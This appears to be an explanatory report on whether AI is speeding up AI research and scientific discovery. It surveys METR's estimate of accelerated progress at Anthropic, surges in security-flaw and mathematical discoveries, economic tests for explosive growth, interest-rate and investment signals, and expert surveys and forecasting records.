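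METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial digest of one of Anthropic's technical reports, describes the method, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a chosen date, and divide the later slope by the earlier one. For example, if the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9.

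METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Allowing for this spread, METR's overall estimate is about 2, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

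METR learned from the interviews that researchers mostly use Claude as an assistant. Claude can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life" there. METR found nothing in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

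Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That reason is sensible, but the public still has to rely on METR's account. One reason to trust that account is that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, as thezvi notes.

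Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up at all, so the index, like time horizons, can't rule out that AI excels only where a computer can check the answer. Another limit is that Anthropic's models are close to full marks on more and more of the index's benchmarks.

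### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The material that Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for the 80% estimate.

But companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more experiment compute to match, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, labour gets 55% of the credit when labour and compute rise together, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. AI may have caused the extra spending, since researchers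 with more ideas need more chips to test them, but a loop that depends on buying more chips is slower than a pure software loop.

Progress has also sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, about when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Coding assistants were too weak then to explain it. One good research direction can therefore nearly double the pace of progress, and another may have caused some of the 2025 acceleration. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent progress is fast even compared with the years after that jump.

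Another check is to work backward from the doubled pace to how productive researchers must have become, as Cotra (2026) does in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute and better software each supplied half of the old progress, and compute growth has not sped up, software must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, effective labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so to sustain the pace for months researchers need a larger boost, perhaps ten times in all.

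Anthropic's staff report a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, people using the most capable internal model in October estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. But the figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR considered it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People answered with little thought, and an individual's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted study, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

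Kwa's estimate implies a much smaller speedup. If coding agents raised output per researcher 2.5-fold in the spring, Greenblatt's formula makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of models' progress comes from software, models as a whole improve only 1.3 times as fast. Several things could explain the gap with METR's 1.9. The models Anthropic's researchers use in the autumn are better than those of the spring, AI helps with more than code, and experiment compute has probably grown. The index may also overstate the acceleration.

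### Has AI changed the pace?

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. If progress there is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 44%, the figure is about 1.4. Using METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for the total speedup, with the 44% share, gives about 1.2. These calculations are rough, and METR wouldn't be surprised by a total well above 1.9, but even a 1.2-fold speedup is a noticeable change across a whole company's research.

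AI now does most of the coding and much of the routine experimental work, while people still make the most important decisions. There is much less evidence about other developers. OpenAI, for instance, says automation explains only part of the recent acceleration in its pretraining loss.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for faster AI progress. As Cotra describes it, the threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI automation is a plausible cause. In November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year.

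Nobody has yet measured whether AI's contribution to AI research compounds. A fixed amount of help from AI would speed up progress only for a while, because the easier discoveries would run out sooner and Anthropic can't hire people fast enough to make up for it. If Anthropic is still improving its models at twice the old rate in late 2027, without a large increase in compute, AI's contribution must have kept growing.

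## Signs in science and the economy

METR's measurements of faster progress come from inside one AI company. If a change on the scale of the industrial revolution has begun, people elsewhere should eventually notice it. Scientists should make discoveries faster, each hour of work should produce more, and a growing share of income should go to the owners of machines.

### Public records of discovery

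In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR used AI agents to gather the public records of discoveries it could find, and looked for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026. It counted all discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI. This avoids judging companies' announcements one by one and includes discoveries where researchers didn't mention AI's help.

| What METR counted | 2025 | 2026 |
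|---|---|---|
| Security flaws disclosed in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Security flaws disclosed in cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Security flaws disclosed in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Security flaws disclosed by Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New combinatorics papers posted online per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

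People are clearly finding security flaws much faster. AI found at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of Microsoft's are credited to AI in any way, and part of the rise may come from people spending more on the search. The counts also overstate the practical effect. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 had low severity. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws rose 45% on the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose 10%. Attackers often take months to use a flaw, so the second figure may catch up.

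METR also tracked seven data series on optimisation, including the NanoGPT speedrun and the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and none clearly accelerated. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the chess rating scale since 2013, and none of that gain is credited to a language model.

This is surprising because a computer can score nearly all of these tasks, so these series should have shot up if AI became excellent wherever a computer can check the answer. METR offers four possible reasons why they didn't. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on these tasks, some problems may suit language models better than others, companies may keep their improvements secret, or the records may be poor. Companies could well be hiding better methods of training AI, but secrecy is a bad explanation for Stockfish, since few people gain from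 hiding a stronger chess program. Perhaps its developers had already found most of the easy improvements.

If so, AI would speed up discovery mainly where people hadn't looked very hard. Until the autumn, that was also a reasonable view of the mathematical results.

### The autumn in mathematics

In August, METR thought that mathematics had accelerated "somewhat". Long lists of famous open problems showed only weak signs of acceleration, with three problems solved with AI's help in 2026. METR considered the seven Millennium problems too few to reveal any trend. Mathematicians had solved one of them since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000.

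In September, OpenAI's model solved the Navier-Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis. The same month, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, three months after Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed. The failed attempt had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

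People and AI solved two Millennium problems in under three months. At the old rate of about one every 25 years, the chance of two or more in a given three-month period is roughly 1 in 20,000. That exaggerates the surprise, because we picked the period after seeing the results, but the chance of such a cluster somewhere in the past 26 years is still only about 1 in 100. Mathematics has sped up on problems that people had worked on very hard.

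How much of this depended on AI is less clear. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. If it is correct, the hypothesis would have been proved at about the same time without AI. Claude's proof would still be equally good evidence of what Claude can do, but weaker evidence that AI has changed the pace of discovery.

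The proof has also changed little outside mathematics so far. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and many theorems already depended on it. They mainly wanted to know why it was true, and finding out may take some time. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* explains that Lean can certify a proof that nobody understands. Alpöge has admitted that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

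An AI that only combines known ideas will run out of easy results sooner than one that has new ideas, so it matters whether the quasi-Riemann proof contains any. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof used many things people had already toyed with, but that as a whole it looked completely different at first glance.

### What cheap checking buys

METR points out that most science can't be judged by a single number. Where such a number exists, results are usually easy to check. The fields with good data on discoveries over time are therefore the ones that suit AI best, and nobody has comparable data for biology or materials science.

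A model's usefulness in a field depends heavily on the cost of checking its answers. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's attempts at a problem succeeds. If each check costs a cent, finding a success costs $100 in checking on average. If each check is a laboratory experiment costing $10,000, finding a success costs $100 million, so a model that could transform the first field could be useless in the second.

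AI's results in mathematics are good evidence of what it can do in software, because testing is inexpensive in both fields. They are much weaker evidence about medicine or energy, where experiments cost more. Those fields would have to change greatly for AI to be transformative. AI could change them by proposing ideas that work far more often, or by making experiments cheaper. Evidence of either would bear on transformative AI more directly than a proof of another famous theorem.

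### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what economic data should look like if computers were about to set off explosive growth. He defined a singularity as the point when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. US productivity growth has usually been around 2%.

He starts from the fact that people need physical goods such as food as well as information, so faster computers matter only as far as they can replace other things, above all labour. Suppose the price of computing falls by 10%. If firms respond by using 20% more of it per worker, they spend more on computing than before, and its share of their costs rises. If they use only 5% more, its share falls. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 in the first case and below 1 in the second.

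The share matters because of a standard equation for growth:

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Effective capital means machines and software, adjusted for quality improvements, and α is roughly capital's share of income. If effective capital grows 10% a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows 4% a year when α is 0.4 and 8% when it is 0.8. The extra output pays for more capital, which speeds up growth further. With an elasticity above 1, α keeps rising toward 1 and growth has no limit in the model.

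Nordhaus derived six tests from this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps some of them up to date, and official statistics help with others.

1. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour should be above 1. Nordhaus found it too close to 1 to tell. Stanford's researchers leave it out because it is hard to estimate reliably.
2. Productivity growth should be rising. This test failed, since growth had peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 on Nordhaus's measure, which allows for capital as well as labour. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, against 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, so it has picked up but is close to its long-run average.
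3. Capital's share of income should be rising. This test passed, as the share had grown by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Labour's share has now fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).
4. The stock of capital should be growing ever faster relative to output. It had been falling slowly, so the test failed. Stanford's researchers dropped this test because very productive machines could push the ratio either way.
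5. Information capital, such as computers and software, should be a growing part of all capital. This test passed, but Nordhaus estimated that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Computing equipment's share has since returned to its level of the early 2000s, and the share of software and research is still rising.
6. Official statistics might be missing a productivity boom. If so, industries that use information technology should show unexplained gains. They didn't, at least up to 2014, and no regularly updated series exists yet.

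Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and repeated this when he published the work in 2021. In his simple projection, capital's share of income would reach 80%, the level at which growth takes off in his model, in about 2100. Capital's share is now about 47%, counting all income that doesn't go to labour. At the same pace it would reach 80% in about 70 years, so the newer figures hardly change the date.

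But a projection of slow trends can't detect a process that starts slowly and then speeds up. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looks fairly ordinary for decades before it takes off after about 70 years. Participants in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also doubted his tests because they rely on a small amount of short-term data. One added that both economic acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, which would be a reason to expect any takeoff to come later. The tests are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun, but they don't help much in predicting when it might.

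Stanford's researchers track 12 series. For each one, they simulate many futures in which it stays near its 2010 level, then compare the actual figure with the simulations. A figure above 95% of the simulations is "strong" evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% is "mild". In July 2026, two series were strong, four were mild and six were neutral. By chance alone, only two or three would be expected to pass the 80% mark. However, the two strong series, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, have been rising since well before modern AI. All three measures of growth in output and productivity were neutral, and the researchers see "no decisive evidence" of transformation.

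### Data centres, firms and jobs

AI companies are already spending on a historic scale. US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of this investment. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3% because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Higher share prices also lead people to spend more, and with this effect included, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

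The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* describes how claims that AI spending produced as much as 92% of US growth in 2025 gave way to estimates as low as zero once economists subtracted the imports.

These effects come from building data centres, and any construction boom of the same size would have similar effects. To judge whether AI is changing the economy, we need to know what people do with the data centres. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cautions that output per hour can rise simply because firms work their existing staff and machines harder. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco remove that effect, and on their measure productivity grew just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output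 per hour grew about 2.5%.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that firms are adopting AI quickly but that most use it lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity probably comes from causes older than generative AI. AI seems to be affecting early-career workers and some narrow occupations, but its effect on jobs overall looks small and mixed. In the third quarter, output rose at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose only 0.1%, which is what automation would produce. However, one quarter is weak evidence, and layoffs stayed roughly flat in September.

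Surveys of workers disagree about whether the share using AI at work is still growing, though two of them show it approaching half, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators*. The Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that, on balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. That figure doesn't cover firms that already use AI and might use it far more intensively.

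### What interest rates can reveal

Statistics on output describe the recent past, whereas prices in financial markets depend on what people expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected TAI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more. People who think they may be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. A standard formula captures both:

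r = ρ + γg + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their spending, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make savings worthless. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, g is 2% and m is zero, the rate is 3%. If people expected 20% growth instead, the rate would be 21%. If they expected 2% growth and a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, it would be 13%.

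Real interest rates are far below those levels. Stanford researchers looked at ten-year US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation and found that the rates are elevated but not clearly outside their historical range. We can infer that investors as a group aren't close to certain that explosive growth or catastrophe will come within ten years.

It is harder to rule out that they consider it possible. Suppose they see a 10% chance of 20% growth throughout the decade and otherwise expect 2%. With the same ρ and γ, the ten-year rate should rise by a little under one percentage point. The effect is small because savers care most about the future in which they stay fairly poor, where their savings are still useful. Rates move by a point for many other reasons, including the AI boom itself. As Furman explains, spending on data centres adds demand to an economy the Federal Reserve already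 considers fully employed, which pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects TAI.

Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall. Nordhaus thought that as superintelligent machines accelerated growth, the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero. Researchers at Stanford expect each extra unit of capital to produce more, which would push rates up. The two claims may partly concern different periods, since rates could rise while people expect a boom and fall once machines are plentiful. People who expect to lose their jobs to AI might also save more, which would tend to lower rates.

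The inference also depends on investors having thought about TAI at all. Informed people who bet against a market they think is wrong should soon move prices toward what they believe. This works badly for TAI, because they might have to wait years for a profit and couldn't spend it if TAI ended in catastrophe.

We can also infer expectations from investment. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. They calculate that a boom big enough to justify the investment projected through 2027 would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This calculation assumes that the firms are spending sensibly. In 1999, the same reasoning would have implied a huge boom from the spending on fibre-optic cable, much of which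 lay unused for years.

### Two readings of small effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one explanation for small economic effects. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Firms have to redesign jobs, regulators have to approve new uses, and people have to learn which outputs to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these changes to take decades, however fast the models improve. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

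Other people draw the opposite lesson from electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) describes how slowly factories adopted it. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The factories that did switch often replaced their steam engine with one large motor, which turned the same shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had given each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines in the order the work required. A sceptic who looked only at productivity figures in 1900 would not have foreseen these gains.

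A related argument holds that official figures understate a new technology's effect on productivity at first and overstate it later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. When a firm's staff spend a tenth of their time redesigning their work, its measured output falls, although the redesign is an investment. Later the firm produces more, with no recorded investment to explain the gain. In February, Fortune (2026) reported the optimistic view that these later gains had begun. It quoted an economist at the research firm Capital Economics who thought AI was already contributing a lot, because output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. The San Francisco figures are evidence against large gains so far.

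Electricity changed most parts of life, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place it a level below the industrial revolution. If AI repeated electricity's history exactly, including the delay, it would be what Narayanan and Kapoor call normal technology. People who expect TAI therefore need a reason beyond this comparison to think AI will go further.

Steam and electricity multiplied what people could do, but Nordhaus suggests that AI might replace the intelligence that makes people necessary. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output of each pilot, while cutting it to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. Machines might also take over the work of automating further tasks, and could then automate tasks faster than people invent new ones.

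Without that last step, gains are limited. Suppose AI made a fifth of the economy's work free, people moved to the other four fifths, and the economy still needed every kind of work in the same proportions. Output would rise by 25%. Spread over ten years, that would add about 2.3 percentage points a year to growth, enough to roughly double recent productivity growth, and then the extra growth would stop. During that decade, nobody could tell from the national figures whether this was the start of a transformation or the whole effect.

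### Data that could separate the readings

If AI takes time to affect the economy, its aggregate effects in 2026 are likely to be small whether it is a normal technology or a precursor of transformative AI. Small effects are therefore little evidence for either view, though they do count against the claim that AI is already transforming the economy. They are no evidence against the path Forethought describes, in which AI improves itself before it changes the economy. On that path, the speed of research inside AI companies would be the better guide.

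If AI took as long as electricity to produce economic gains, they would appear two to four decades after firms adopted it, in the 2040s or later. Waiting for them would not soon settle whether today's AI is a precursor of transformative AI. People who appeal to such a delay should therefore say how long they expect it to last, because otherwise no data could prove them wrong.

Comparisons between industries could help sooner. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper, divides the economy into a sector that makes AI and one that uses it. AI can speed up its own development in the first sector while firms in the second are still reorganising. The price of using AI and the share of income that goes to the owners of AI systems would show how far AI has spread. The price is expected to fall whether or not AI replaces labour. If AI does replace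 labour, the owners' share should also rise outside the software industry, as it would with an elasticity above 1.

So far the gains are concentrated in software-producing industries, which make up about 6% of the US economy outside farming but contributed more than 40% of the speed-up in productivity growth after 2017. Most of that speed-up came before generative AI. The paper's estimates fit two explanations, that firms haven't reorganised enough and that output depends on the tasks AI does worst. These lead to different forecasts, because firms will eventually finish reorganising, but a task that AI can't do may remain a limit. The best way to tell them apart is to look at firms that reorganised early. If their output per worker levels off while the models keep improving, the remaining human tasks are probably the limit.

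Firms that use AI are hard to study with official data. Most rent it through the cloud, and statisticians record the rent as an ordinary running cost, so the AI isn't counted in their capital. Bontadini and colleagues want to reclassify part of this spending.

One of Stanford's series comes closer to testing for TAI. It traces spending on a product back through the whole supply chain to measure how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If capital's share reached 100%, machines would be making machines without any human labour, which no normal technology has achieved. Capital's share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. A sustained rise there would be hard to explain as a normal technology spreading slowly, even if GDP growth still looked ordinary.

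## Expert surveys, forecasts and their track record

Economic data may take decades to settle whether today's AI is a precursor of transformative AI, and AI companies keep much of the evidence about their own research secret. Many people therefore rely on what AI researchers and forecasters expect. Experts can weigh kinds of evidence that nobody knows how to combine in a formula. But they can also adopt each other's opinions, and readers can't tell from a forecast alone which of the two produced it.

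### The largest survey

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third survey, which 2,778 people answered in late 2023. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to think about what would be feasible, not about what people would adopt. The procedure went like this:

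1. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and chose the years. The others received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and chose the probabilities.
2. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points.
3. They averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%.

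Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. If three respondents put the chance of such machines by 2040 at 100%, 45% and 5%, the average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, although two of the three think the machines probably won't exist by then.

The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that 10% of invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. The table gives the years by which the average respondent saw a 50% chance.

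| Survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Late 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the forecast date for AI being able to do every task was 2061. That date moved one year earlier over the next six years, then 18 years earlier over the following two and a half. The biggest shift came in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

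### What the 69-year gap says about wording

In 2023, the forecast dates for when machines could do every task and when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people were 69 years apart. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about occupations and tasks got different answers. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may make automation seem harder. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have forecast adoption, although they were told not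 to. This is plausible, because Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake in their RAND study, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment.

Smaller changes to the question also matter. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability gave a 50% date 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The answers about mathematics were also inconsistent with the rest. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, in about 27 years. That is 2050, three years after they expected machines to surpass people at everything.

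Few respondents seem to have had a settled belief about a date, so 2047 and 2042 are poor dates to plan around. The change between surveys is more informative, because the questions stayed the same. Even the more cautious half of the 2023 respondents expected human-level machines in 34 years, compared with 37 for the 2022 respondents. The expected date has moved earlier with each survey. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should be surprised by fast progress about as often as by slow progress. The pattern therefore suggests that AI researchers have tended to underestimate how fast AI would progress, though three revisions are too few to be sure.

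The December 2024 answers are also old, and they probably under-represent researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a small poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years.

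The poll also asked whether current methods are enough to reach AGI, which bears more directly on whether today's AI is a precursor. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% said that current methods suffice. At least 18% of the sample must have said both that AGI is here or close and that it needs a breakthrough, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 doesn't necessarily believe that today's models are an early stage of it.

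### What would change researchers' minds

Surveys rarely record respondents' reasons for their answers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about AI that does AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 through personal connections and recommendations, so proportions among the interviewees are weak evidence about the whole field.

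Twenty of the 25 people counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research, then runs whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though many doubted that the result would be explosive. Company researchers mostly thought the path was already clear, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and many of them expected having good ideas to be harder for AI.

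Company researchers might see a clearer path because they see better evidence. One said that colleagues remember how objections raised two and four years ago turned out to be false. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Academics have incentives too. One professor said that in academia, "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough."

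Field and colleagues asked what observations would change people's minds, and several answers are specific enough to check:

- A researcher at a leading company suggested waiting for a time horizon of 40 hours, perhaps five doublings away. At the four-month doubling time this person assumed, it would arrive around spring 2027. METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours, on a different set of tasks, is roughly on schedule.
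- A professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error.
- A nonprofit researcher wanted AI to train a medium-sized model almost without help, even if it couldn't do so reliably, or to make AI researchers ten times as productive.
- A PhD student wanted AI to propose a new approach to post-training and verify that it works on a fairly large model.
- A researcher at a large technology company wanted models to get better at judging research ideas in areas they had not trained on.

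The milestones for coding are close or have passed. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggest that it is much less clear whether those that depend on judgement are close. Nearly all the milestones in the study would be signs of faster progress, so someone who believes in faster progress could wait years for them without having to give up that belief.

### Panels and forecasting platforms

Panels survey the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and highly accurate forecasters every month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). LEAP asked about timelines again in April and May 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics.

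LEAP's best-known forecast is easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer by itself. A reader objected that the panel had instead been asked how panelists would describe progress in 2030. The average would be 23% if everyone were sure that 23% of the panel would call progress rapid, even though nobody would expect a majority to do so. It could also be 23% if everyone saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would call it rapid.

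Economic forecasts predict much less change. A March 2026 Chicago Fed working paper, co-written by Tetlock (2026), compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and US growth of 2.5% a year. That is above the official medium-run forecast of 2.0%, but far short of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A minority may expect explosive growth, but the typical AI company employee evidently did not expect TAI to transform the economy by 2030.

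Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and build up a record, whereas on a prediction market they bet money. Metaculus has two well-known questions about general AI, and each requires one system to meet a list of conditions. The easier question asks for a system that passes a Turing test, gets 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, beats three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The harder one asks for a system that can:

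- pass a two-hour Turing test, with images and audio, against judges who are trying to catch it out;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body;
- average 90% on a broad academic test, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on these questions have dropped from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, or around 2030. The exact criteria make the questions possible to grade, but like other trait lists, they could exclude a system that transforms research but can't build the car.

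### How scored forecasts have done

Forecasts are worth trusting when they come true more often than they would by luck. One way to score them is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* assesses forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030. The table shows their median forecasts for five benchmarks.

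| Benchmark | Best score at the end of 2024 | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

These are good forecasts, but the group did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. It gave 60%, 30% and 65% chances that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in three areas, and OpenAI raised all three. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge calibration.

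People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. The two groups may disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean, so a forecaster can be right about next year's scores and wrong about where they lead. A good record of predicting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's date for transformative AI.

Later forecasts were less accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of predictions, including those he made as a LEAP panelist. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most predictions. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most.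 AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

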